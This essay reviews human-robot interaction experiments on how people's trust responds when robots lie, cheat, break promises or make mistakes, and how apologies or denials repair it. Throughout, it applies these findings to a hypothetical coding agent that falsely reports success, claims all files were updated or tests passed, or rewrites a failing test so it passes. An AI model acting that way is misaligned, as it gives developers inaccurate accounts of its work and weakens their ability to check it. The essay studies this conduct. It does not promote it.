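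Lies can also reduce trust in people who didn't tell them. In *Do Lies Erode Trust?* (Gawn and Innes, 2018), participants played a game in which another player either lied to them or told the truth, then played a trust game with different players. Being lied to reduced trust in the second game, even after controlling for payoffs, mood and beliefs about how honest people in the experiment were overall. If this holds for machines, a developer who catches one agent making a false report might also check another agent's work more closely.

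Not every lie has this effect. In the four studies of *Prosocial Lies* (2014), people passed more money to someone who had told a lie that benefited another person, whether they had experienced the lie or only observed it. Intentions affected trust far more than deception did. However, *Prosocial Lies* treats passing money as a measure of trust in someone's benevolence, and people can trust a partner's goodwill without believing what the partner says next. The false promises in the 2006 experiment served only the partner who made them, so they may have damaged trust by revealing selfishness as well as dishonesty. A machine's false success report seldom benefits the user, but the user may not see it as selfish either.

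The partner in the 2006 experiment had no record of good conduct when the bad rounds began, though a short record may do little to protect trust. In another of the 2015 experiments by Haselhuhn and colleagues, the partner played fairly for four rounds, and 93% of participants passed the money in the fifth. The partner then kept the money twice, and only 9% of men and 22% of women passed it in the seventh and last round. The partner had not lied, and participants probably also passed less often because they knew it was the last round.

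The 2006 design made it easier for trust to recover in one respect. Participants saw the partner's fair decisions even when they refused to pass any money, so they still got evidence that the partner had changed. A developer who stops delegating to an agent, however, gets no new work from it to judge.

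## False statements by a game-playing robot and a driving assistant

A machine's false statement is harder to interpret than the broken promises in the money game, because machines often go wrong without anyone intending it. Users can see the same statement, causing the same damage, as a competence violation if they attribute it to a malfunction or as an integrity violation if they think it was a lie. Researchers have studied how people choose between these explanations since at least 2010, first with robots in games and later with simulations and written scenarios.

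### An unearned win at rock-paper-scissors

Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati studied behaviour similar to a false success claim in *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot* (2010). People played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either played fairly or cheated. In one cheating version, the robot lost a round and announced that it had won. In the other, it changed its gesture to win. The researchers counted the words players spoke to the robot, and afterwards asked them to describe its behaviour and rate it on traits such as fairness and honesty.

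*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that players saw more agency, meaning a capacity to act on purpose, in a robot that cheated than in one that played fairly, and more in a robot that changed its gesture than in one that only announced a win. *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that players may judge deceptive actions in a game to be deliberate and verbal deception to be unintentional. Players therefore seem to have been more likely to take the false announcement for a malfunction. But counting the words they said to the robot can't show how many did so, since people also talk to machines that malfunction.

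A robot that falsely announces a win may have misread the player's hand. But if the robot changes its gesture, that suggests it had detected its loss and was acting to avoid it, because it would have no reason to change a gesture it had registered as a win. Similarly, a coding agent that reports that all tests passed when one failed may have misread the result. A developer has less reason to think so after finding that the agent rewrote the failing test to make it pass.

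The robot's false claim to have won was also easy to detect, because the player could see both hands. Few people would tell a lie that the listener can disprove immediately. A false report about 15 files stays believable until someone opens the right file. It would work better as a lie, so developers might suspect deceit more readily than the players did.

Even so, the announcement harmed the robot's reputation. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), players in both cheating groups rated the interaction as less fair and less honest than players who had faced the fair robot did. The lower honesty ratings don't prove that players saw the false statement as intentional, since some people may call a statement dishonest simply because it was false.

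### Cheating to win and cheating to lose

A changed gesture may look deliberate partly because the robot gains from it. Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors to win, to lose, or to tie from either a winning or a losing position. Yasuda and colleagues report that people were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version. Rule-breaking alone can't explain the difference, because the robot broke the rules in every version. But the player loses whenever the robot wins, so the effect could come from the player's loss instead of the robot's gain, since people may look for someone to blame when they lose. The distinction matters for coding agents because a false success report harms the user without any obvious gain to the agent.

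Yasuda and colleagues asked whether breaking any social norm would have the same effect. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a robot that an experimenter controlled from outside the room. Twice in the middle ten rounds, after losing, the robot changed its gesture and declared itself the winner, swore, insulted the player, or stretched its hand, depending on the group. On average, players in the cheating group spoke 35% of their words in those two rounds, compared with 15% for players the robot insulted, 10% for those who heard it swear and 7% for those who saw it stretch.

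Swearing and insults amused more people than cheating did, while cheating provoked more anger, confusion and surprise. In written answers after the game, players attributed agency and mental states (beliefs, intentions or desires) to the cheating robot more often than to the stretching one. One player commented that it had "rigged the game in his own favor". The swearing and insulting robots didn't differ reliably from the stretching one on these measures. But with only 20 people in each group, the study couldn't reliably distinguish cheating from swearing or insults either.

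A robot that visibly cheats can lose about as much trust as a person who does the same. Ullman and colleagues showed 179 people videos of the board game Battleship, in which a human or a robot either followed the rules or moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. Viewers rated the player's fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, which the researchers combined into one score out of seven. The human scored 5.38 when honest and 1.88 when cheating, a drop of 3.5 points. The robot scored 5.63 and 2.36, a drop of 3.3 points. The small difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

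Viewers seemed less sure that the robot had meant to cheat, though. Cheating raised the human's intentionality rating by 0.8 points and the robot's by 0.4, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. The videos didn't include a player who misplaced a ship by mistake, so they can't show an integrity penalty. But the results suggest that people can lose trust in a cheating machine even if they are less sure of its intentions than they would be of a person's.

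### A warning about police who weren't there

In these games, people saw the cheating as it happened. Rogers, Webber and Howard, in *Lying About Lying* (2023), studied a lie that people discovered only later, and varied whether the machine admitted to lying. They had 341 participants online and 20 in person, and used a driving simulation in which the participant takes a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant falsely warns of police ahead to make the driver slow down.

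After the drive, the assistant gave one of five responses. In three of them it admitted the deception, with a plain apology for deceiving the driver, a more emotional apology, or an apology explaining that it had lied to stop the driver from speeding. In the fourth it said only "I am sorry", without mentioning the lie. In the fifth it neither apologised nor admitted anything.

None of these responses restored trust completely. The bare apology did best, ahead of all three apologies that admitted the lie. Among participants who learned from the apology that the assistant had lied, the explanation worked best.

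The bare apology and the plain admission differ in little more than the mention of deceit, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of telling people that a false statement was deliberate. Admitting deceit made the apology less effective. Drivers would have learned little from the admission if they had already assumed that the assistant lied, so many had probably assumed a fault, such as a bad sensor reading. Rogers and colleagues interpret the result this way, and argue that people tend to treat false information from a robot as a system error unless they learn otherwise. This tendency would work like the high rate of honest mistakes in the earlier Bayes example.

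The job interviews suggest another explanation. Drivers who half suspected the assistant of lying may have taken its admission as confirmation, as observers did when Ballou apologised for deliberate wrongdoing. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask drivers, before the assistant responded, why they thought the warning was false.

Under either explanation, the more candid apology restored less trust. A coding agent that says only "I'm sorry, one file was missed" may therefore recover more trust than one that says it received a write error and reported success anyway. But the fuller answer better helps the developer judge whether to rely on the agent's next report. The vague apology could also reduce trust if the developer later reads the log and decides the apology was part of the deception.

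The assistant's motive may also have made the drivers judge it less harshly. It lied to make them slow down, which it could present as concern for their safety, although they were hurrying to a hospital. A false success report usually can't be excused in this way.

### Stating what the machine believed

People who attribute most machine falsehoods to error may still think that a machine can lie. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people think so with a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken is an experienced employee in half the versions and an advanced robot in the other half. He thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he tells a guest that she isn't in the hotel. In some versions she is in her office, but in others she has gone out without his knowledge, which makes his statement accidentally true. Kneer recruited 399 people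 online and analysed the answers of the 333 who met his criteria, which included passing attention and comprehension checks.

When the statement was false, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% still said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

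The human and the robot differed clearly only in how often participants thought they intended to deceive the guest when the statement was accidentally true. Kneer's regression results imply that about 97% of participants thought so of the human in that case, compared with 78% for the robot. When the statement was false, the figures were nearly equal, at about 83% for the human and 85% for the robot. People may therefore be a little less likely to think a machine intended to deceive when its statement turns out to be true.

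The hotel story states what Ken thinks, which removes the uncertainty that the drivers faced, so these results need not conflict with the driving experiment. Accounts of lying usually name three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Kneer cites a 1981 experiment by Coleman and Kay in which the speaker's belief had the most influence on whether people called a statement a lie, and actual falsity had the least. A developer who finds the unchanged file has evidence only of falsity, and has to infer the belief and the intent. Kneer's experiment shows that people will readily call a robot a liar once they accept that it said something it believed to be false, but it doesn't show how often they would infer that belief on their own.

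A machine's knowledge also affects how people judge it when it causes harm without saying anything false. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 participants read about Jarvis, who grows potatoes with a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Whether Jarvis knew affected ratings of how wrongly he had acted far more than whether anyone fell ill did, and the effect was similar for all three.

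When Ken's statement was false, more of Kneer's participants said that he had lied than said that he had intended to deceive the guest. Kneer reports a reviewer's suggestion that some of them saw an "indifferent lie", which a speaker tells without caring what the listener comes to believe. A coding agent that writes "all 15 files updated" out of habit may be closer to this than to deliberate deceit. If users count indifference to the truth as lying, they may impose an integrity penalty even when they don't think the agent set out to deceive them.

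### Lies that people approve of

People who recognise a deception don't always condemn it. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 participants one of three stories. In one, a care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although it knows he died about three years ago. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday rental. In the third, a robot carrying a couch in a shop says it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything.

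| Story | Mean approval (−100 to 100) | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive | Not sure | Cited programming or inability to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about the husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 | 38 | 14 |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 | 32 | 25 |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 | 38 | 46 |

Participants found the false answer and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. When Rosero and colleagues asked how participants would justify the false answer, 64 said that it prevented harm and 34 that it spared Maria's feelings. Only ten said that nothing could justify it, compared with 58 for the secret filming. A good motive apparently made an outright lie acceptable to many people, and may also have made them reluctant to call it deceptive. Only 55% did so, although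 this story, like the hotel story, says that the robot knew the truth. But Rosero and colleagues asked a different question from Kneer's and offered "not sure" as an answer, so their percentage isn't directly comparable with his.

Readers of the filming story gave a third explanation besides lie and malfunction, which was that somebody had used the machine to deceive. Of the 161 people who read it, 111 said the owner or manager of the house had also acted deceptively, 16 named the programmer or creator, and only 32 said nobody else was involved. By contrast, 132 of the 169 who read about Maria thought only the robot had been deceptive. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a 2024 review of research on human-robot interaction, go further and hold a robot's developers solely responsible for its deceptions.

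The stories differed in victim, motive, stakes and setting at once, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings which difference mattered most. Participants were also judging something that happened to somebody else. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi excluded studies of imagined third parties from their review because they wanted to know how deception affects the people deceived.

### When an error starts to look like a lie

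People don't always assume that a machine's false statement is a malfunction. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie misstated how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of the students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable.

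Like the rock-paper-scissors robot that claimed wins it hadn't earned, Robovie had only announced a false result. It hadn't changed a gesture, which would have exposed the cheating. But its false count cost the students money, and they had reason to be sure of the real number. People can hold someone morally accountable for carelessness, so holding Robovie accountable doesn't mean they thought it intended to deceive. Still, the accusations show that a spoken falsehood can lead some people to suspect a lie, at least when they lose something because of it.

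People react differently to learning that a machine deceived them on purpose. In the 2011 study *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, a robot announced who had won each round of a game and subtly misled the players to even out their wins, which the researchers hoped would keep them playing for longer. When the researchers revealed the trick afterwards, some players liked the idea, while others lost interest, mainly because they thought it unfair. The referee wasn't competing, so its deception may have been easier to forgive than cheating by robots that take points for themselves, such as the rock-paper-scissors robot discussed below.

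Even openly playful deception can reduce trust. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that teased people the way Turkish street vendors do, repeatedly moving an imitation ice cream cone out of reach before handing it over. Each of the 91 participants also received the cone from the same arm without tricks. People enjoyed the teasing more than the plain handover and rated the robot as more competent when it teased them, but they trusted it less and felt less safe. The robot deceived people through movement rather than false statements, and they may have trusted it less partly because it moved quickly and unpredictably near their hands.

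Information about what the machine knew is the best-supported of the factors that could make a false statement look like a lie. The hotel story supplied this information, the driving assistant's admission confirmed it, and players in rock-paper-scissors could infer it from the changed gesture. Benefit to the machine also seems to matter, but the evidence comes from games in which the player lost whenever the robot gained. Most of these experiments were done before coding agents were in everyday use. People who have since grown used to confident errors from AI may be slower to suspect a lie, or they may be less willing to accept error as an excuse.

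A typical false success report offers little of this evidence. The agent gains nothing that the developer can see, its words could reflect an honest miscount, and no narrator explains what it had registered. A developer who finds the unchanged file and looks no further will probably call it a bug, at least the first time. If she opens the log and sees that the agent received a write error before reporting success, she learns something close to what readers of the hotel story learned about Ken. She still has to decide whether the agent took the error into account when it wrote the report.

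## A robot that broke a promise and then apologised or denied it

People who can't tell whether a machine made an error or deceived them may rely on the machine's own explanation. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) tested how much such an explanation matters. The robot always broke the same promise in the same way, but the study varied whether it seemed to do so by mistake or on purpose, and whether it then apologised or denied what it had done.

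### Immobilised for 15 seconds

The 82 participants, aged 18 to 32, each played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against a humanoid robot called Echo. Both players shot at asteroids for points. In some rounds, one player received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the other player's spaceship for 15 seconds. Participants earned about 90 points on average when they blasted the asteroids and about 58 when they immobilised Echo, so immobilising usually meant giving up points to frustrate the opponent.

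Before round 3, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but it broke that promise during the round. It immediately exclaimed to half of the participants that it had hit the wrong button, which made the act look like a competence violation. To the others it said "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made the act look like an integrity violation. After the round, Echo either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied pushing the button and said it didn't know how that had happened.

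Participants received their own power-ups in rounds 4, 6 and 9, so they could retaliate. After the game, they rated their trust in Echo and how strongly they agreed that it had lied to them. The figures marked "about" are calculated from other averages in the paper.

| Echo's reaction and later response | Retaliated in round 4 | Trust (1–7) | "Echo lied to me" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button", apology | 14.3% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
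| "Wrong button", denial | 28.6% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Celebration, apology | 30.0% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Celebration, denial | 60.0% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

Retaliation roughly doubled when the robot celebrated and when it denied breaking its promise. Most participants said strategy influenced their choices, but many of those who retaliated at the first chance also mentioned revenge. One wanted to "get Echo back for lying to me".

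The trust ratings show a different pattern. When Echo had blamed the wrong button, participants trusted it 0.8 points more after an apology than after a denial. When it had celebrated, they trusted it about 0.3 points more after a denial, though that difference could be due to chance. The effect of the response depended on how Echo had reacted, and this interaction was statistically significant.

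### The same act with a different explanation

Echo broke the same promise to every participant, and each lost 15 seconds as a result, so any difference between the groups has to come from what Echo said. The two groups that received an apology give the best estimate of the integrity penalty, because neither heard a denial. Trust was 3.54 when Echo had seemed to break the promise by mistake and 2.88 when it had celebrated, a difference of about 0.7 points.

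Some of that penalty may be for the robot's gloating rather than for the intent it revealed, which it could have revealed by calmly saying it had changed its mind. The study had no group in which Echo kept its promise, and participants didn't rate their trust before the game. It can therefore show that one group ended up trusting Echo less than another, but not how much trust either had lost.

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants in a simulated military mission followed a human or robotic partner that was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired only perceived ability. The researchers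 found no difference between human and robotic partners. The partner did not lie in either version, so people can apparently judge a machine to have less integrity just because it decided to put them at risk.

In Echo's game, the difference in retaliation soon disappeared. In rounds 6 and 9, participants who had heard the celebration immobilised Echo in 19% of their choices, compared with 21% for those who had heard it blame the wrong button. In the money game described earlier, by contrast, a gap between deceived and undeceived players appeared after several fair rounds. Retaliation may fade faster because one act of revenge can be enough. Twelve participants immobilised Echo only once. This doesn't prove that they trusted it again, and the ratings after round 10 still differed between the two groups that had received an apology.

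Some participants never took revenge. Twenty said they had also promised not to immobilise Echo, and 18 of them kept that promise throughout, even though Echo had broken its own. They also trusted Echo more than the others did. Sebo and colleagues suggest that these may simply be trusting people. Similarly, *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study, found that people with a stronger general tendency to trust were more receptive to a robot's apology.

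### Denying what the player saw

Participants had watched their own ship stop and heard Echo react to it. When Echo then denied pushing the button, it added a second falsehood to the broken promise, and participants had every reason to recognise the denial as false. A coding agent does something similar if it insists that it renamed all 15 files after the developer has shown it one that still has the old name.

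The two "wrong button" groups are the closest comparison of an admitted failure with a false claim. Both saw what looked like the same slip, but one heard Echo admit it and the other heard Echo contradict its own exclamation. Trust was 0.8 points lower in the second group, a gap at least as large as the 0.7 points between an apparent slip and a deliberate act when Echo apologised for both. But the denial also lacked the apology's regret and assurance about the future, and the study can't separate the effect of leaving these out from the effect of the falsehood. A group in which Echo said nothing after the round would have helped to separate them.

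Sebo and colleagues concluded that their data didn't support the idea that participants saw the denial as a further violation. Participants who heard a denial were no more likely overall to agree that Echo had lied. But the question was poorly suited to detecting a second lie, because participants weren't told which statement to judge and many probably already counted the broken promise as a lie. Even those who heard Echo blame a wrong button press and apologise rated their agreement that it had lied at 5.05 out of 7 on average.

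Participants were most likely to agree that Echo was a liar when it celebrated and then admitted breaking its promise. As with the driving assistant, admitting the deception may have removed the remaining doubt. A robot that celebrates a move and then denies making it might seem confused or faulty, which would explain why fewer participants called it a liar. If so, a blatant falsehood can make a machine seem less dishonest but more likely to be malfunctioning.

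In the accountant's interviews, denying deliberate wrongdoing helped only while guilt was uncertain. Echo's denial after celebrating raised trust only slightly, if at all, and was followed by twice as much retaliation as its apology. The denial probably did little good because the players had seen the act, so they were no less certain of it. It also included no regret or promise to improve, and it gave them another false statement to resent.

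Plain evidence doesn't always defeat a denial, though. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) studied a company accused of corruption and reached the conclusion in their title, *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. People reading about corruption have to trust somebody else's evidence, whereas Echo's opponents saw the act themselves. But another study of organisations, *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, found in an experiment with 368 people that an apology repaired trust better than a refusal or an excuse because people found it more credible. The apology also had an effect that worked against trust.

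The most trusted version of Echo called its move a slip and apologised, so a company could exploit this result by programming a machine to describe deliberate choices as slips. Sebo and colleagues warn against this, partly because it would mislead people about what the machine can do and what it is trying to do.

### Failures without a broken promise

In her master's thesis, *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, Zhang (2021) questioned whether people judge robot failures by the same rules as human failures, since they tend to see robots as having less of a mind. She collected 743 observations online on three types of failure named after programming errors. In programming, a syntax error breaks the rules of the language, a semantic error misuses valid code, and a logic error lets the program run normally but produce the wrong result. The robot apologised and took the blame, apologised but blamed something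 else, gave a denial, or did not respond.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that after a competence violation, denial was more harmful than no attempt at repair. Apologising and taking the blame did better than denial, but no better than apologising and blaming something else. In the accountant's interviews, by contrast, taking the blame had worked better than blaming something else. People may find it plausible that a robot failed because of something outside its control, such as a bad sensor or connection.

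A second online experiment from 2023, with 1,027 observations, again tested every combination of the three failure types and the four responses. Trust repair by robots partly resembled trust repair by people, but the best response did not depend on the type of failure in the way it had for people. Logic failures damaged trust the most, and the apology that took the blame worked best. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which surveys research on robots that recover from failures, also treats that apology as a reliable default.

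The result for logic failures is relevant to false success reports because a program with a logic error gives no sign that anything is wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that people saw semantic and syntax failures as competence violations, but they don't include logic failures in that list. People may be less sure how to judge a machine that runs smoothly but gets the answer wrong. However, every failure in these experiments was technical, so the experiments can't show how people respond to a robot they believe is dishonest.

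Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf tested both kinds of violation. The robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation after either kind, so their results don't support the idea that machines should deny integrity violations. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) compared compensation, apology, denial, explanation and silence, and found compensation the most effective.

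What a robot says after losing a person's trust may matter little in practice. Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared robots that tried to repair trust with robots that didn't. According to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood considered the overall effect too small to be useful.

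### When the mistakes continue

An apology for a first mistake is easy to accept because nothing has contradicted it yet. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested what happens when the mistakes continue. The experiment had 240 participants, according to a University of Michigan School of Information news article (*Robot*, 2023). Each worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that fetched boxes for them to check against a serial number on a display. The team gained a point for each correct box it processed and lost one for each wrong box. The robot fetched the wrong box three times, and each time it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better.

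No response fully restored the robot's perceived ability or integrity, but apologies, explanations and promises did restore its perceived benevolence, or how well-meaning it seemed. Denial was consistently the least effective response.

University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, in which the robot denied its mistake by falsely claiming success: "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong". If the robot in the 2023 experiment used similar words, its false success claims did worse than its admissions after exactly the same mistakes. However, participants could check the serial number at once, so they had no time to do further work that relied on the false claim, as a developer might before she finds the unchanged file.

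It is less obvious why perceived integrity stayed low in the groups whose robot admitted every mistake, since fetching the wrong box isn't dishonest. The mistakes may have made people doubt what the robot said. A robot that promises to get the right box next time, and then doesn't, has broken its word even if it tried. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites another experiment in which trust fell more sharply when a robot broke such a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. In the warehouse, however, promises did about as well as explanations, which don't commit the robot to anything, so broken promises can't be the whole reason.

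Participants may also have carried their low opinion of the robot's skill over to its integrity. In Kim and colleagues' pilot, accusing the accountant of mere ignorance also lowered his or her integrity rating. Or participants may have concluded that the robot didn't care about getting the box right, because it kept apologising without changing. Esterwood notes that the 2023 experiment measured trustworthiness only once, after the task, so it can't show whether perceived integrity fell a little with each mistake or suddenly at the third.

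The experiment also does not establish a limit of three mistakes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that because there were only ten boxes to process, trust may not have had time to recover before the next mistake. In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert looked at trust after each of three mistakes and found that the robot's responses made a significant difference after the second, but not after the first or third. That pattern does not fit a steady decline in the value of apologies.

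Repeated false reports give a developer a better reason to doubt an agent's honesty than repeated wrong boxes do. In the earlier invented example, where agents often misjudge their own work, one false report lowered the developer's confidence that the agent was honest from 90% to 84%. A second would lower it to 76% and a third to 66%, even though each report could easily be an honest mistake.

This calculation treats the three reports as independent. If the same bug caused all of them, such as always missing files that spell the setting differently, the second and third add little evidence about the agent's honesty beyond the first. The direction of the errors would be more informative. An agent that merely miscounts should sometimes understate its work, reporting 14 files when it has changed all 15. A developer who finds only errors that exaggerate success therefore has reason to suspect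 something other than bad counting.

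## Robots that cost their team points by mistake or on purpose

Sebo and colleagues had the robot Echo press the same button in every game, so that only its words made the act look accidental or deliberate. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell instead designed a search game in which the scores show whether the robot made a mistake or acted for its own gain. Its team loses the same number of points either way.

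### Red circles and pink triangles

In *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022), a player and a robot search a grid for hidden targets over ten rounds. A gold star adds 100 points to the team's score. A red circle takes 100 points from the team and gives the finder nothing. A pink triangle also takes 100 points from the team, but adds 100 to the finder's own score. A robot that collects red circles commits a competence violation, and one that collects pink triangles commits an integrity violation, because it gains at the team's expense.

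The player can't see what the robot is collecting. At the end of each round, she decides whether to add its result to the team's score or discard it, and the game shows her what the robot collected only after she chooses. Her decision therefore depends on how the robot behaved in earlier rounds. Her choices measure how much she relies on the robot, much as a developer relies on an agent when she merges its changes without opening the files.

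About 100 people played the game online. Trivedi and colleagues report the preliminary result that the integrity violation significantly affected trust, but they don't give the size of the effect.

The design depends on players seeing it as a mistake when the robot picks up a red circle, but a robot that does so round after round could also look like a saboteur. Players also had to remember what three abstract shapes were worth, and anyone who mixed up the circle and the triangle would have misjudged the robot. For a planned three-dimensional version, the researchers replaced the shapes with fire extinguishers, fires and life potions, whose effects are easier to guess.

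### A partner that keeps its coins

Nagy's master's thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (2023), summarises a study by Robinette and colleagues that used another version of the game, with gold coins. In that study, people trusted a selfish robot less overall than an incompetent one, shared points with it less often and hesitated longer before deciding. Nagy then repeated part of the study.

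Her participants played seven 30-second rounds with a robot called Pepper, which searched out of sight. After each round, each player chose whether to share their coins with the team or keep them. If both shared, the game multiplied their coins together and added the result to the team score. If only one shared, that player got nothing for the round and the other kept their own coins.

Pepper found coins and shared them in the first three rounds. In the last four, it either still shared but had found no coins, or found between three and five and kept them. In both cases, a participant who shared got nothing, because their coins were multiplied by Pepper's contribution of zero. Pepper had proposed at the start that they work as a team, and repeated this after each good round, so keeping its coins also meant going back on its word.

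The table shows results for the two groups, of 23 and 28 participants, in which Pepper did not comment on its failures. Ratings are out of seven.

| Measure | Pepper found no coins | Pepper kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 |
| Honesty, after round 4 | 5.86 | 3.00 |
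| Honesty, after round 7 | 5.14 | 2.54 |
| Participants keeping their own coins, round 5 | 17% | 39% |
| Participants keeping their own coins, round 7 | 22% | 61% |

A single selfish round opened a gap of nearly three points in perceived honesty between the two robots. The gap hardly changed over the next three rounds, because both robots' honesty ratings fell a little more each time. But overall trust was almost the same in the two groups, because the questionnaire averages ratings of skill and morality. Participants thought the selfish robot was more competent but less ethical, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

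Participants' choices support an integrity penalty more than Nagy concluded. She found no reliable difference between the groups in how often people kept their coins. But her test compared the groups' percentages for all seven rounds, and in four of them participants chose before seeing a violation. In the last round, 17 of 28 people with the selfish robot kept their coins, compared with 5 of 23 with the incompetent one. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. Across all ten groups in her experiment, including those in which Pepper did comment, Nagy also found that people shared significantly less often after the integrity violation.

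Participants who kept the coins may have been predicting what Pepper would do next, not expressing anger. Pepper kept its own coins whatever the participant did, so they couldn't punish it that way, whereas Echo's opponents could punish Echo by immobilising its ship. A robot that found nothing this time might be luckier in the next round, while one that chose to keep four coins will probably do so again. A developer could likewise stop delegating to an agent that misreports its work without feeling betrayed.

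Pepper's performance ratings are harder to explain. After round 4, participants rated the robot lower when it had found four coins and kept them (4.31) than when it had found none (5.45). By round 7, both ratings were about 3.9. Nagy suggests that people took "performance" to mean how good a teammate the robot was, as well as how well it searched. In the laboratory, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found a clearer pattern, in which integrity violations reduced moral trust more and competence violations reduced trust in the robot's performance more.

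### Four apologies and no improvement

In Nagy's full experiment, which had 217 participants after exclusions, Pepper responded to each of its four failures with an apology, a denial, an explanation, an offer of compensation or silence. Participants' moral trust in Pepper and their willingness to work with it again were lower after the integrity violation, whichever response it gave. Nagy and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their 2025 article on the five responses.

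Moral trust was lowest, at 1.90, in the group where Pepper apologised for keeping the coins, compared with 3.09 where it kept them and said nothing. The groups were small, and Nagy found no reliable difference in moral trust between any two responses in her follow-up test. But when she combined the two kinds of violation, participants rated Pepper reliably less honest if it apologised than if it stayed silent. Pepper apologised after one round and repeated the violation in the next, so participants had good reason to think the apology was insincere.

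Offering compensation worked better than apologising, though by the same reasoning it should have failed too. Pepper offered to find extra coins for the team in the next round or to give up some of its points. In the groups where it had trouble finding coins, it then found none in any of the remaining rounds. Yet participants in those groups who received the offer were more willing to work with it again (5.05) than those who heard an apology (3.43) or nothing at all (4.00). The offer may have sounded more helpful than regret even though nothing came of it. The result fits poorly with the idea that people always penalise a machine for words that turn out to be untrue.

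Pepper's denials come closest to a false success claim. In one, the robot said, "I did contribute to the team score!" This was false when Pepper had kept its coins, as the score display had just shown. When Pepper had found no coins, the claim was true only in the sense that it had shared a score of zero.

Pepper's denials did no worse than its apologies, although they should have if people judge false claims more harshly than admitted failures. After Pepper had failed to find coins, average moral trust was 3.75 in the denial group and 3.76 in the apology group. After it had kept its coins, the denial group had higher moral trust (2.45 against 1.90) and was more willing to work with Pepper again (3.07 against 1.77). None of these differences was reliable, but they don't follow the pattern of the earlier experiments with Echo and the warehouse robot, where denying a mistake did worse than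 apologising for it.

Nagy's exclusions may have made the denials look better than they were, or at least made them hard to judge. She dropped participants who couldn't correctly say what Pepper had decided in the last two rounds, because they seemed not to have been paying attention. But anyone who believed Pepper's false claim to have contributed would also have answered wrongly. The group that heard Pepper deny keeping its coins lost 7 of its 21 members to exclusions of all kinds, compared with 14 of 101 in the other four groups with a selfish robot. Some of those excluded may have believed the claim and never learned that it was false.

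### A loan that came back short

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2022 conference paper by Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, found no sign that integrity violations did more damage. The 44 participants each started with $50 and played five rounds as a banker, lending a runner between $1 and $13 each round. The runner promised a return, collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn money, and then decided how much to send back. Participants believed the runner was either a person in another room or the small humanoid robot on the desk beside them, but the runner's moves were prerecorded.

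In rounds 3 and 4, the runner committed one of three violations. In the ability violation, the banker watched the runner bump into buildings and stray into areas with no boxes. In the integrity violation, the runner performed normally but sent back less than it had promised. In the benevolence violation, it mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings only the runner could keep. The banker received the same amount of money in each case.

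Among the ratings, only perceived ability depended on why the runner had cost the team points, falling most when the runner had played badly. Perceived integrity and benevolence fell by similar amounts after all three violations, and the amount participants then lent did not depend on the reason either. Ratings partly recovered in the fifth round, when the runner behaved well, and integrity ratings recovered no more slowly after a broken promise than after poor play. This is one of the few tests of recovery after a robot's integrity violation, but it covered only one round.

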